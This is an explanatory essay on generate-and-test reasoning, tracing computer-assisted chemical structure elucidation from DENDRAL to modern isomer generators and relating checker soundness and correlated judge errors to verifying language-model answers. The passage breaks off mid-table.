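# Generate-and-test systems with independent checkers: what sixty years of computer-assisted structure elucidation show about trustworthy AI reasoning

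## What generate-and-test is, and the chemical problem that tried it

Generate-and-test is a problem-solving method in which a generator proposes candidate answers and a checker accepts, rejects or scores each one. Someone who has forgotten the code to a three-digit bicycle lock uses this method when they try 000, 001, 002 and so on. They need no idea of what the code might be, because the lock opens only for the right one.

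The method appeals to people working in artificial intelligence (AI) because, with a good enough checker, the candidates could come from anywhere, including a program that nobody trusts. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, produce fluent answers that are sometimes wrong, so developers often have a model write many answers to one question and keep one that passes a check. Chemists have tried the same arrangement since the mid-1960s, writing programs that list the molecular structures an unknown sample could have and test each one against measurements of the sample. Working out how the atoms of an unknown molecule are connected is called structure elucidation, and using these programs to do it is called computer-assisted structure elucidation, or CASE.

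### Two guarantees

A generator is complete if it leaves out no possible answer within its stated limits. Counting from 000 to 999 is complete for a three-digit lock, but none of those codes would open a four-digit one. *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993) is a retrospective on a Stanford program whose developers proved that its generator was complete. It adds that a generator should preferably list each candidate only once. According to the Stanford retrospective, a generator with gaps would be unconvincing, and one that repeats candidates would be inefficient or might never finish.

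A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer to the question as formally stated. That formal statement is called the specification, and if it is badly written, a sound checker accepts correct answers to the wrong question. Proof checkers, small programs that verify every step of a mathematical proof, are the standard example of sound checkers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes them from unit tests, which run code on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, and from language models that act as judges. Unit tests and language-model judges both accept some wrong answers.

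A sound checker and a complete generator support different kinds of argument. If the checker is sound, every answer it accepts is right, however bad the generator is, and gaps in the generator only mean that some right answers are missed. If the generator is complete, one can argue by elimination. When the checker never rejects the right answer and only one candidate remains, that candidate must be right, even if the same checker would accept wrong answers to another problem. CASE programs rely on elimination because no measurement of a molecule amounts to a sound checker. Lindsay and colleagues point out that philosophers have called this kind of argument induction by enumeration since at least the 17th century.

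### How many wrong answers survive

Most checkers make errors of two kinds. A false acceptance passes a wrong candidate, and a false rejection discards the right one.

Suppose a generator lists N candidates, exactly one of them right, and the checker accepts each wrong candidate with probability F. On average, (N − 1) × F wrong candidates survive. With N = 1,000,000 and F = 0.001, about 1,000 wrong candidates survive alongside the right one, even though the checker rejects 99.9% of the wrong ones. A survivor picked at random then has about a 1 in 1,001 chance of being right. F must be below about one in a million for the expected number of wrong survivors to fall below one. The tolerable error rate shrinks in proportion as the list grows, so a checker that works well on short lists can fail on long ones at the same error rate.

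Now suppose the generator left out the right answer. About 1,000 candidates still survive, all of them wrong. A user can't tell from the output that the right answer is missing, because including it would make the list only one candidate longer.

If a complete list of candidates has no duplicates, the right answer appears only once, so a false rejection loses it for good. Stroebl and colleagues consider false rejections the lesser problem for language models, because one can keep drawing answers until a right one passes. This works only if the generator can produce right answers repeatedly.

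For generators that draw answers at random, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let p be the chance that one drawn answer is right, t the chance that the checker accepts a right answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A single draw is then both right and accepted with probability a = tp, and accepted at all with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the system draws N answers independently and submits one of the accepted answers at random, it submits a right answer with probability

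(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the result approaches a/s, the share of accepted answers that are right. If p = 0.1, t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, one draw succeeds 9% of the time and ten draws 51%, but no number of draws gets past 67%. With the same checker and a generator with p = 0.01, the ceiling drops to 15%. The generator's quality therefore affects the ceiling unless f is zero. In that case a/s equals 1 for any generator that is ever right, and a bad generator only needs more draws.

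### When two checkers err together

How much a second checker helps depends on how often it makes the same errors as the first. Suppose it also accepts wrong candidates at a rate of 0.001. If its errors are unrelated to the first checker's, it passes about one of the 1,000 wrong survivors. If it errs on exactly the same candidates, it passes all 1,000. Even if only a tenth of the first checker's false acceptances get past the second, 100 wrong candidates remain, a hundred times as many as with unrelated errors. Adding a checker also raises the chance of losing the right candidate. If each checker independently rejects it 5% of the time, the pair loses it almost 10% of the time.

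Two events are independent if one happening doesn't change the probability of the other. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, which described how to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the task with each other, and each program had to pass 200 test cases before it counted as finished. In 1984 Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Some of the shared faults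 were errors in geometry. For example, more than one programmer had allowed for only one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line. One explanation that Knight and Leveson consider is that certain parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to make similar mistakes.

Language models that serve as judges show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, choose the better of two answers. Each model was right on 91–93% of the pairs, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The paper also converts such overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors.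 For a panel of ten judges, made by prompting each of five smaller models in two different ways, ρ was 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. This number does not predict how often a majority vote is right.

Agreement between models, then, is a weaker sign of correctness than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label how pairs of sentences relate logically, and took the majority opinion of 100 people as the truth. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

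Independence between checker and generator also matters, because a checker's rate F depends on which wrong answers it receives. Iyengar compared 17 language models on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises with unit tests, and used a fuller set of tests to establish which programs were correct. Of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, 1.5% had passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. Anyone who switches generators therefore has to measure F again.

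### Atoms, isomers and the length of the list

An atom's valence is the number of bonds it normally forms with other atoms: one for hydrogen, two for oxygen, three for nitrogen and four for carbon. A double bond counts as two. A molecule can then be treated as a mathematical graph, with atoms as points and bonds as the lines joining them. A molecular formula gives only the number of atoms of each element. C₂H₆O stands for two carbons, six hydrogens and one oxygen, and the valences allow exactly two ways of connecting them. Ethanol, the alcohol in wine, has the oxygen at the end of the chain (C–C–O), while dimethyl ether, a gas at room temperature, has it in the middle (C–O–C). In both molecules, the hydrogens take up the remaining bonds.

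Isomers are different molecules made of the same numbers of the same atoms. Their number typically grows exponentially with the size of the molecule, as Rieder, Oliveira and colleagues (2023) note in *Development of an open-source software for isomer enumeration*. C₆H₁₂O₂ has 1,313 isomers. C₈H₆N₂O, with only eleven atoms besides hydrogen, has 109,240,025, according to *Computational mass spectrometry for small molecules*. For deoxyuridine, a small natural molecule with the formula C₉H₁₂N₂O₅, McKay, Yirik and Steinbeck (2022) count 1,795,817,811,706 in *Surge*. These figures exclude stereoisomers, whose atoms are connected in the same way but arranged differently in space, as a left hand differs from a right.

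McKay and colleagues' program, surge, shows how a computer can write out such a list without gaps. It starts from the molecular formula and builds every possible skeleton of points and lines, leaving out the hydrogens. It then assigns chemical elements to the points in every distinct way that the valences allow. Finally it makes each line a single, double or triple bond, in every distinct way, after which the hydrogens fit in only one way. At each stage it discards arrangements that are rotations or reflections of one another, so that no molecule appears twice. For lysopine, C₉H₁₈N₂O₄, the stages produce 534,493 skeletons, about 3.0 billion skeletons with elements, and 5,979,199,394 molecules, all in a few minutes. McKay and colleagues report that surge and MOLGEN, an older generator, produced the same numbers, which is good evidence that the lists are complete. The comparison only covers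 lists of up to about 2.1 billion molecules, because MOLGEN stops there.

The list is complete only if its assumptions hold. If the chemist has the molecular formula wrong, or an atom in the sample forms an unusual number of bonds, the right structure is not on the list.

### What the spectra reveal

Chemists mostly rely on spectra to find out which isomer they have. A mass spectrum records the masses of the fragments a molecule breaks into. In the classic instrument, a beam of electrons hits the molecules, many of them break apart, and electric and magnetic fields sort the charged pieces by mass. Some bonds break more easily than others, such as single bonds compared with double bonds, so the chemist can reason backwards from the fragments to a molecule that would break that way. A precise measurement of the whole molecule's mass usually also gives the molecular formula, which the generator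 needs to start.

The mass spectrum is a rather weak checker. In *CASE via MS*, Kerber, Meringer and Rücker (2006) took the spectrum of methyl pentanoate (C₆H₁₂O₂) and used a program to predict how all 1,313 isomers with that formula would fragment under known reaction rules. The tallest peak is at mass 74, and 264 of the isomers can produce a fragment of that mass, so a filter based on that peak would have a false acceptance rate of about 0.20. When Kerber and colleagues ranked the isomers by how much of the whole spectrum each could account for, the correct one came 16th. Over 100 compounds, the correct structure was on average 27% of the way down its list, compared with 50% for a random order. One reason is that two structures can yield the same set of fragments, so comparing fragment masses cannot distinguish them. Another is that Kerber and colleagues could predict which fragments appear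 but not in what amounts.

Elyashberg, Blinov and colleagues (2009), in *Computer-assisted methods for molecular structure elucidation*, measure such progress in bits. If the data narrow N possible isomers to n, with the right one still among them, they have supplied log₂(N/n) bits, so each bit halves the list. Identifying methyl pentanoate takes about 10.4 bits, of which the peak at mass 74 supplies 2.3, while identifying deoxyuridine would take about 41.

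A nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum records how atomic nuclei respond in a magnetic field. The position of a nucleus's signal, called its chemical shift, depends on the surrounding atoms, and chemists state it in parts per million (ppm). Elyashberg and colleagues consider NMR the richest source of structural information, and they observe that a missing signal often narrows the list of candidate structures more than a present one. If a carbon spectrum is empty between 150 and 200 ppm, the molecule very probably has no carbonyl group, a carbon with a double bond to oxygen. A signal there could come from a carbonyl group or several other groups.

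Meiler and Meringer (2002), in *Ranking MOLGEN Structure Proposals by 13C NMR Chemical Shift Prediction with ANALYZE*, tested carbon NMR on complete lists of isomers. They chose ten compounds at random, each with 9 to 12 atoms besides hydrogen, and generated every isomer of each, which gave lists of 463 to 709,259 structures. A neural network predicted the carbon shifts of each candidate, and the program ranked the candidates by their distance from the measured spectrum. The right structure came first in all ten cases, a far better result than with mass spectra, but the margins were sometimes thin. For one compound with 447,891 isomers, the predicted shifts differed from the measured ones by 0.97 ppm for the right structure and 1.30 ppm for the runner-up. Meiler and Meringer noticed that this gap tends to narrow as the list gets longer, and they knew from work on larger molecules that wrong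 structures eventually overtake the right one. A longer list contains more wrong structures that can score well, just as it contains more that can pass a yes-or-no test.

### Why the problem suits the method

A molecular formula has a finite number of isomers, N, and Elyashberg and colleagues describe structure elucidation as rejecting N − 1 of them. Few questions outside mathematics come with a complete list of possible answers. The spectrum is measured from the sample, so a flaw in the generator cannot alter it. In this respect the check is more independent than one language model's opinion of another's answer. The independence is not perfect, because a program has to predict each candidate's spectrum, and the people who write the prediction rules may share assumptions with those who set the limits of the list.

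The main obstacle is the number of possible structures. Elyashberg and colleagues put the number of isomers of a medium-sized complex molecule at 10²⁰ to 10³⁰. Surge produces at most about 22 million structures a second, so even 10²⁰ would take it more than 140,000 years. They estimate that generating every isomer before testing works for molecules of up to about 15 atoms besides hydrogen. For larger molecules, chemists have to use part of the evidence earlier, as constraints, which are conditions, inferred from data or assumed, that every candidate must meet, such as the presence of a certain ring or the absence of a carbonyl group. The generator then builds only structures that satisfy them. This saves an enormous amount of work, but it makes the result depend on the constraints being true. A checker with a poor theory of spectra may rank the right structure 16th, where a chemist can still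 find it, but a false constraint keeps that structure off the list, so every remaining candidate is wrong.

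## 1964 to 1974: a generator proved to miss nothing

DENDRAL, the Stanford program whose developers proved its generator complete, grew out of plans to look for life on Mars. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist, moved to Stanford in 1959, and in 1960 NASA asked him to set up an instrument laboratory there. In his 1987 memoir, *How DENDRAL was conceived and born*, Lederberg recalls that mass spectrometry soon became the preferred method for chemical analysis, partly because it does not require guessing beforehand which molecules will turn up. Chemists could look up an unknown compound's spectrum in a library. But as Lindsay and colleagues explain, Mars might have compounds that no library contained, and for those Lederberg needed a way to work out the structure from the spectrum itself.

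Lederberg began by finding the molecular formulas that fit a given mass. If hydrogen weighs 1, carbon 12 and nitrogen 14, a fragment of mass 14 could be one nitrogen, one carbon with two hydrogens, or fourteen hydrogens, though the valences rule out the last. Determining how the atoms are connected was harder. In a set of reports to NASA known as DENDRAL-64, he outlined how to represent molecules as graphs and generate all the possible ones.

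Meanwhile, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum had been looking for a scientific problem through which to study induction, the step from observations to a hypothesis that explains them. He wanted a real task instead of the puzzles and games that other AI researchers were using. He had met Lederberg in April 1963 at a meeting on computer models of thought. When he joined the Stanford faculty in January 1965, he asked Lederberg for a suitable task, and Lederberg suggested working out structures from mass spectra. In a message reproduced in Lederberg's memoir, Feigenbaum recalls that the algorithm first struck him as similar to the part of a chess program that lists the legal moves. A prototype of the generator existed by the end of 1965, and by early 1967 the group had a working program to experiment with. The program never went to Mars because NASA had frozen the design of its Viking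 mission by 1970, when no computer fit for space flight was powerful enough to run DENDRAL.

### Listing molecules without rings

*Applications of Artificial Intelligence for Organic Chemistry* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1980) describes how the generator works. In the foreword, Carl Djerassi, the Stanford chemist who advised the project on mass spectrometry, explains that chemists determining a structure want a complete list because they must be able to claim that they considered every structure compatible with the evidence. Chemists planning how to make a molecule, by contrast, don't need to have thought of every possible route.

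The name DENDRAL comes from "dendritic algorithm", where dendritic means branched like a tree. In mathematics, a tree is a connected graph without rings, and Lederberg's original algorithm handled only molecules of this kind. A description of such a molecule can start from any of its atoms, so the same molecule has many descriptions, and a program that didn't account for this would list it many times.

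Lederberg got around this with the mathematician Camille Jordan's 1869 theorem that every tree has exactly one centre. The centre is either an atom whose branches each contain fewer than half of all the atoms or, only when the number of atoms is even, a bond with half the atoms on each side. Hydrogens don't count here, so butane, C₄H₁₀, has four atoms. In its straight-chain isomer, C–C–C–C, the centre is the middle bond, with two carbons on each side. In its branched isomer, the centre is the carbon attached to the other three.

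The algorithm builds each molecule outwards from its centre:

1. Choose a centre, which is either a bond or an atom of one of the elements in the formula.
2. Divide the remaining atoms among the branches in every way that respects the valences and the limit on branch size.
3. In each branch, choose the atom that attaches it to the centre, and divide the rest of the branch among smaller branches. Repeat until no atoms are left. The size limit no longer applies, because the attaching atom already provides a unique starting point.
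4. Write the result down with the branches in a fixed order.

C₄H₁₀O is small enough to work through by hand. It has five atoms besides hydrogen, so the centre is an atom and no branch from it can contain more than two of the others. The formula has too many hydrogens for any ring or double bond.

If the oxygen is at the centre, it forms two bonds, so the four carbons must split into two branches of two, which gives diethyl ether. If a carbon is at the centre, three carbons and the oxygen remain. A 2 + 2 split puts two carbons in one branch and a carbon and the oxygen in the other. This second branch can attach through its carbon or its oxygen, giving two structures. A 2 + 1 + 1 split gives three structures, because the oxygen can be a branch by itself or share the larger branch with a carbon, which can again attach through either atom. A split into four single atoms gives one structure.

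| Centre | Branch sizes | Structures | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 2 + 2 | diethyl ether | 1 |
| Carbon | 2 + 2 | 1-butanol, methyl propyl ether | 2 |
| Carbon | 2 + 1 + 1 | 2-butanol, isobutanol, isopropyl methyl ether | 3 |
| Carbon | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | tert-butanol | 1 |
| | | Total | 7 |

The algorithm misses nothing because every ring-free molecule has a centre, and the branches around it must have one of the combinations of sizes that the algorithm tries. The same is true of the smaller branches inside each branch, down to single atoms. Each molecule has only one centre, so the algorithm can't reach the same molecule from two different starting points.

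It could still list the branches in two different orders, which is why the fourth step matters. DENDRAL writes a molecule as a line of text, with a dot for each single bond leading away from the centre. Propane, a chain of three carbons, is C..CC, meaning a central carbon with two bonds, each leading to another carbon. Diethyl ether is O..C.CC.C. Methyl propyl ether could be C..C.CO.C or C..O.CC.C, depending on which branch comes first. The project's rules, called the canons of order, allow only one of these, which is the molecule's canonical name.

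### How fast the lists grow

Seven isomers are easy to list, but the number grows quickly with the size of the molecule. Lindsay and colleagues' 1980 book gives counts for amines, here meaning ring-free molecules with one nitrogen and no double bonds. There are 4 with three carbons, 17 with five, 1,238 with ten, 124,906 with fifteen and 14,715,813 with twenty. Each extra carbon roughly doubles the count for the smallest of these molecules and multiplies it by about 2.6 for the largest.

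Variety among the atoms matters as much as size. Rieder and colleagues count 366,319 isomers for the alkane C₂₀H₄₂, which contains only carbon and hydrogen, so adding one nitrogen to twenty carbons multiplies the total by 40. Glycine (C₂H₅NO₂), the simplest amino acid, has five non-hydrogen atoms, like C₄H₁₀O, but it has 38 ring-free isomers instead of 7 because it contains three elements besides hydrogen and has room for a double bond. Leucine, an amino acid with nine non-hydrogen atoms, has about 10,000. According to the 1980 book, the true numbers were often ten times what professional chemists had estimated, which is a good reason to distrust anyone's feeling that they have thought of all the possibilities.

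This kind of growth was also the standard objection to the method. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, wrote that searching through all possibilities would be too inefficient for any problem worthy of the name. Lederberg thinks Minsky had in mind chess, which has about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves, and replies that lists of 10⁶ to 10¹² candidates are both interesting and feasible. In 2022 McKay and colleagues reported that surge had reached the top of that range by producing all 2,029,911,211,739 isomers of sulphostin, C₅H₁₃N₄O₅PS, in 63 hours. For larger molecules, Minsky's objection still holds unless the chemist can supply constraints.

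### Why rings were harder

A tree always has a centre, but in a ring every position may look the same. A program can attach two chlorine atoms to different carbons of a six-carbon ring in 15 ways, but these give only three different structures: the chlorines are neighbours, have one carbon between them, or sit opposite each other. The other twelve are rotations and reflections of these three. Comparing each new structure with all the earlier ones would catch the duplicates, but with millions of structures it would take far too much time and memory, and at one stage DENDRAL ran in 16K words of memory.

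Lederberg had also devised a notation for molecules with rings, but the group could not turn it into a generator as they had for trees. Around 1970 they wrote a special program for molecules with one ring. In 1974 Harold Brown, Larry Hjelmeland and Larry Masinter solved the general problem. Their method treats each ring system as a single large atom, or superatom, in a tree, which reduces the problem to the one Lederberg had already solved.

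The 1980 book illustrates the method with C₁₀H₁₉N. A ring-free molecule with ten carbons, one nitrogen and only single bonds would have 23 hydrogens. Each ring or double bond reduces the hydrogen count by two, so this molecule, with four fewer, has two in total. The generator treats a double bond as a ring of two atoms, so it can handle every case in terms of rings.

The generator first divides the atoms between ring systems and a remainder, in all possible ways. One division puts all ten carbons into a single system of two connected rings and leaves the nitrogen outside. The generator then reduces the ring system to the points where rings meet. In the most common arrangement, there are two such points, joined by three lines. The generator finds this pattern, called a vertex graph, in a catalogue.

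Now it puts the other eight carbons back along the three lines. There would be 45 ways to do this if the lines were distinguishable, but they are interchangeable, so only 10 are different. Placing 4, 4 and 0 carbons on the lines gives two six-membered rings that share a bond, as in naphthalene, the substance in old-fashioned mothballs. Placing 5, 3 and 0 gives a seven-membered and a five-membered ring that share a bond. Placing 8, 0 and 0 gives a ten-membered ring with a double bond.

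The generator next decides how many bonds each ring atom keeps free for atoms outside the ring, and then which element goes where. All of these steps are the same mathematical problem of distributing labels over a set of objects without producing two arrangements that a symmetry would turn into each other. Each label can destroy some of the symmetry, so the program must track what remains. Brown and colleagues found one labelling algorithm that handles every step.

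Finally, the tree generator joins the ring systems to the leftover atoms, using each superatom's list of symmetries to avoid duplicates. In the example with two six-membered rings, the nitrogen could attach to any of the ten carbons, but this gives only three different molecules.

### What the proof covers

Brown, Hjelmeland and Masinter proved that their algorithm generates every distinct structure with a given number of atoms of each type, and generates each one only once. Lindsay and colleagues say that completeness is difficult to prove and that duplicates are even harder to avoid, because some structures have so many symmetries.

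This theorem is about graphs, so it would hold even if the points stood for something other than atoms. Lindsay and colleagues suggest computer programs and circuit designs as possible applications, though they knew of no actual use outside chemistry. The theorem does not show whether a molecule could exist, and many of the structures on an unrestricted list would be too unstable to isolate. It also does not cover stereoisomers, for which the project later wrote separate programs.

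The program could also fall short of the algorithm, partly because its catalogue of vertex graphs was incomplete. According to the 1980 book, the catalogue had several thousand entries and covered "most vertex graphs of chemical interest". It included all those with up to 18 points and three lines meeting at each point, enough for systems of ten rings if double bonds count as rings. But it had only some of the graphs in which four lines meet at a point, and the program broke up more complicated points using what the book calls tricks. Most known molecules need only the graphs with three lines at each point, so the practical risk was probably small. Still, a missing entry could have made the program miss a structure even if all its code was correct.

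The 1974 proof also left open whether the code was correct. Lindsay and colleagues wrote in 1993 that there is no way of proving that a program correctly embodies a complex algorithm. They did "not seriously doubt the program's correctness", because it had produced the right number of structures in many cases where someone had computed the number independently, and because the group had checked it extensively against examples worked by hand. The group also rewrote the generator at some point to make it faster. The proof applied equally to the new version, but any test of the old code would have had to be repeated.

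How good is an independent count as evidence? Mathematicians had been trying to count isomers for almost a century before DENDRAL. Lederberg mentions an attempt by Arthur Cayley in 1874, which he calls fallacious, an improvement by Henze and Blair in the 1930s, and George Pólya's work of 1936 on generating functions. A generating function is a series whose coefficients are the numbers one wants to know. For branches made only of carbon and hydrogen, with single bonds and no rings, Pólya's method gives

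A(x) = 1 + (x/6) × [A(x)³ + 3A(x)A(x²) + 2A(x³)],

where the coefficient of xⁿ is the number of different branches with n carbons, and the 1 stands for a lone hydrogen. The carbon that attaches the branch has three places for smaller branches, and the division by six averages over the six ways of rearranging them. Working out the series term by term gives 1 + x + x² + 2x³ + 4x⁴ + 8x⁵ and so on, so there should be eight branches with five carbons.

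DENDRAL's method gives the same number in a different way. One carbon attaches the branch, and the other four can form a single smaller branch (4 ways) or split 3 + 1 (2 ways), 2 + 2 (1 way) or 2 + 1 + 1 (1 way). The 1980 book lists all eight. The formula counts molecules without constructing any, so a mistake in the generator's code cannot affect it. Agreement between the two is therefore strong evidence that the list is complete.

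This check has limits. The totals would still agree if the program left out one structure and listed another twice. The check also works only where someone has a formula, and molecules with rings, for which the generator is most complicated, are harder to count. *Counting Chemical Isomers with Multivariate Generating Functions* (2025) extends the approach to multiple bonds and several elements, but its worked examples are two families of molecules, one built outwards from benzene and the other from naphthalene. A count of one such family can check only that part of a generator's list.

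### How later generators compare

Developers of newer generators test them against existing ones, and much of what they publish is about speed. Yirik, Sorokina and Steinbeck (2021) report in *MAYGEN* that their program was on average 47 times faster than PMG, another open-source generator, and three times slower than MOLGEN. MOLGEN has long been the standard for comparison, but its code is not public, so outsiders can judge it only by its output.

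McKay and colleagues could compare surge's totals with MOLGEN's for only two of the 30 molecular formulas on their list, because the other 28 have more isomers than MOLGEN's built-in limit allows. For those 28, McKay and colleagues estimated MOLGEN's running time from the point where it stopped, and the total comes from surge alone.

Agreement between programs is also weaker evidence when the programs are similar. MOLGEN, MAYGEN and enu, the generator by Rieder and colleagues, all use a method called orderly generation, which represents a molecule as a table of the bonds between numbered atoms. Numbering the atoms differently can give different tables for the same molecule, so the program keeps only the table that is largest when read row by row. For example, ethanol without its hydrogens is C–C–O, and its atoms can be labelled C1, C2 and O. The entries for the pairs C1–C2, C1–O and C2–O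 are 1, 1, 0 if C1 is bonded to the oxygen, and 1, 0, 1 if C2 is. The program keeps the first table and discards the second. Like DENDRAL's canonical names, this lets the program recognise a duplicate without storing the structures it has already produced.

Rieder and colleagues took the algorithm for enu from a 1994 doctoral thesis that also underlies MOLGEN, so a mistake in the thesis might well appear in both programs. Surge builds structures in separate stages with different tools, so a match between surge and MOLGEN is better evidence than one between enu and MOLGEN.

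Two programs' totals are comparable only if both count the same things, which is easy to get wrong. The 1980 book gives 11 isomers for the ketone formula C₄H₈O, with a note that this is the total number of possible ring-free structures. Counting by hand gives 15: three with a double bond between carbon and oxygen, eight alcohols with a double bond between carbons, and four ethers. The missing four are enols, alcohols whose oxygen sits on a doubly bonded carbon, and DENDRAL's list of unstable groups excluded them. The program apparently worked as its users had specified, but the note was wrong to call 11 the total.

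The one documented difference between surge and MOLGEN is of the same kind. Chemists draw benzene as a ring of six carbons with alternating single and double bonds, although all six bonds are alike. If two neighbouring carbons each carry a chlorine atom, the bond between them can be drawn as single or double. The two drawings are different graphs but show the same molecule. Surge lists both, so it produces four structures for the three dichlorobenzenes. McKay and colleagues had to switch off MOLGEN's detection of such rings before they could compare the totals. Enu merges the duplicates for simple six-membered rings like benzene's but can miss them in more complicated ones. The three programs could therefore report three different totals for the same formula without any of them omitting a molecule. For a chemist who reasons by elimination, a duplicate is less dangerous than an omission, but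 it can make two candidates seem to remain when there is only one.

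## 1965 to 1978: testing candidates against a theory of mass spectra

The formula C₈H₁₆O has 790 ring-free isomers, or 698 after DENDRAL drops those its developers considered too unstable to exist. In 1965 the Stanford group began building a larger system, Heuristic DENDRAL, to work out which isomer a sample contained. It was named after the heuristics, or rules of thumb, that it borrowed from chemists. The system placed the generator between two programs that used knowledge of mass spectra. A planner first read the measured spectrum and restricted what the generator could build. After generation, a checker called the PREDICTOR predicted each finished candidate's spectrum and compared it with the measured one. Lindsay and colleagues call this arrangement plan-generate-test.

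### One ketone through the program

Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, in *Heuristic DENDRAL*, use 3-octanone as their example. It is a ketone, which means that its carbonyl group sits between two carbons. On one side is an ethyl group, with two carbons, and on the other a chain of five:

C–C–C(=O)–C–C–C–C–C

3-Octanone has a mass of 128. In the spectrometer, ketones tend to break next to the carbonyl. If the five-carbon chain comes off, the ethyl group and the carbonyl remain, with a combined mass of 57. If the ethyl group comes off instead, the fragment left has a mass of 99, and it can then lose the carbonyl as carbon monoxide (mass 28) to leave 71. In the McLafferty rearrangement, a hydrogen moves to the oxygen and the chain breaks one bond further out, leaving a fragment of mass 72.

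The planner's rule for ethyl ketones requires tall peaks at all four of these masses, where "tall" means more than a tenth as high as the highest peak. On a scale where the highest peak is 100, the measured heights were 80 at mass 57, 31 at 99, 36 at 71 and 44 at 72. The planner therefore put the ethyl ketone fragment on GOODLIST, its list of fragments that every candidate must contain. The rule for methyl ketones requires a tall peak at 58, and the rule for propyl ketones requires one at 86. Both peaks had a height of only 2, so the planner put these fragments on BADLIST, its list of forbidden fragments. It also put alcohols on BADLIST, because they should show a peak at 110 or 111 and there was none.

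The generator treats each GOODLIST fragment as a superatom. The ethyl ketone fragment already contains six of the eight carbons, so the program had only two left to place. It found three ways of placing them, so the plan cut the candidates from 698 to three: 3-octanone itself, 5-methyl-3-heptanone and 6-methyl-3-heptanone.

To test a candidate, the PREDICTOR starts with a list containing one ion, the whole molecule carrying a charge. It looks for rules that apply to this ion. The rule for ketones, for example, applies to any ion with a carbonyl between two carbons, and specifies which bonds break and how abundant each fragment should be. The PREDICTOR adds the fragments to the list and applies the rules to them too, since fragments can break again. The masses and abundances on the final list make up the predicted spectrum. Heuristic DENDRAL discards any candidate whose predicted spectrum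 is incompatible with the measured one, and ranks the others by how well their predictions match it.

*On Generality and Problem Solving*, by Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, reports a later run in which the planner left four candidates for 3-octanone and the PREDICTOR ranked the right one first. The PREDICTOR also ranked the right one first among four candidates for 6-methyl-3-heptanone.

### Which bonds break

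The PREDICTOR can be only as accurate as its theory of how molecules break, and the group tried several theories. The simplest was the zero-order theory, which assumes that every bond that can break will break, one at a time. The group first used it inside the generator, to abandon structures before they were finished. For example, a cluster of two carbons, three hydrogens and two oxygens has a mass of 59. If a partial structure contains this cluster and the spectrum has no peak at 59, the generator stops building on that structure.

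This worked for amino acids, in which nearly all bonds do break. Of glycine's 38 ring-free isomers, the program considered 12 stable, and the zero-order theory reduced these to 8. The PREDICTOR then rejected 7 and kept the right one. Leucine was harder. Of its roughly 10,000 isomers, the program considered 3,275 stable, and the zero-order theory reduced these to 288. The PREDICTOR rejected 277 of them, and the right structure tied for second place among the remaining 11.

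Feigenbaum and colleagues report that the zero-order theory failed for other classes. If some bonds in a molecule rarely break, the theory predicts peaks that never appear, and a program that rejects structures for missing peaks will reject the right one. A program could instead reject only structures that cannot account for an observed peak. But the theory assumes any bond may break, so almost every structure can account for almost every peak, and this test would accept most wrong candidates.

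The group next wrote separate rules for each class of compound. Chemists knew these rules mostly from experience and had never written them down systematically. Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969), in *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, reconstruct how a programmer obtained the rules for ketones from a chemist. The chemist begins by naming three processes, including the McLafferty rearrangement. When asked how strong the peaks from the loss of carbon monoxide are, he looks through a notebook of spectra, notices that some were not recorded below mass 40, and estimates that these peaks are about half as strong as those of the fragments they come from. At the next session he adds two effects he had forgotten to mention. The program's rule for loss of carbon monoxide, printed in Lindsay and colleagues' 1980 book, sets the abundance at 50%.

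Rules like these are precise enough to separate similar molecules, but they hold only for the class they describe. For an unfamiliar compound the program needed something more general, and later versions used what the group called the half-order theory. It allows almost any bond to break, with three restrictions:

1. A fragment may result from one cleavage or a pair of them. Each cleavage breaks one or two single bonds, with at most three broken bonds in total. Double bonds, triple bonds and the bonds of aromatic rings such as benzene stay intact.
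2. Two bonds from the same carbon may not both break, unless one of them leads to a hydrogen.
3. At most two hydrogens may move between fragments.

The half-order theory does not predict which of the permitted breaks will happen. The program MSPRUNE used the theory to reject candidates that could produce a given peak only through complicated breaks. A second program, MSRANK, scored candidates by how much of the whole spectrum they could explain, giving more weight to tall peaks and heavy fragments. Lindsay and colleagues generally found ranking more effective than rejection.

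The three candidates for 3-octanone show what such a theory can distinguish. Breaking any one carbon–carbon bond in 3-octanone gives fragments with masses of 15, 29, 43, 57, 71, 85, 99 and 113. 6-Methyl-3-heptanone gives the same eight masses, so a list of single breaks cannot separate the two. 5-Methyl-3-heptanone gives neither 43 nor 85. It should rank lower, because 43 is the highest peak in the measured spectrum and this candidate can produce it only by breaking a second bond. Separating the first two requires knowing how often each bond breaks, which is the kind of detail the class rules supplied.

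### Results by class

Feigenbaum and colleagues tabulated the program's performance on several classes of ring-free compounds. For amino acids and ketones, the counts below show how many candidates were left after the PREDICTOR's test. For the other classes, they show how many candidates the plan allowed, using both the mass spectrum and an NMR spectrum.

| Class | Compounds tried | Most isomers for any compound | Compounds with one candidate left | Longest final list |
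|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amino acids | 5 | about 10,000 | 2 | 11 |
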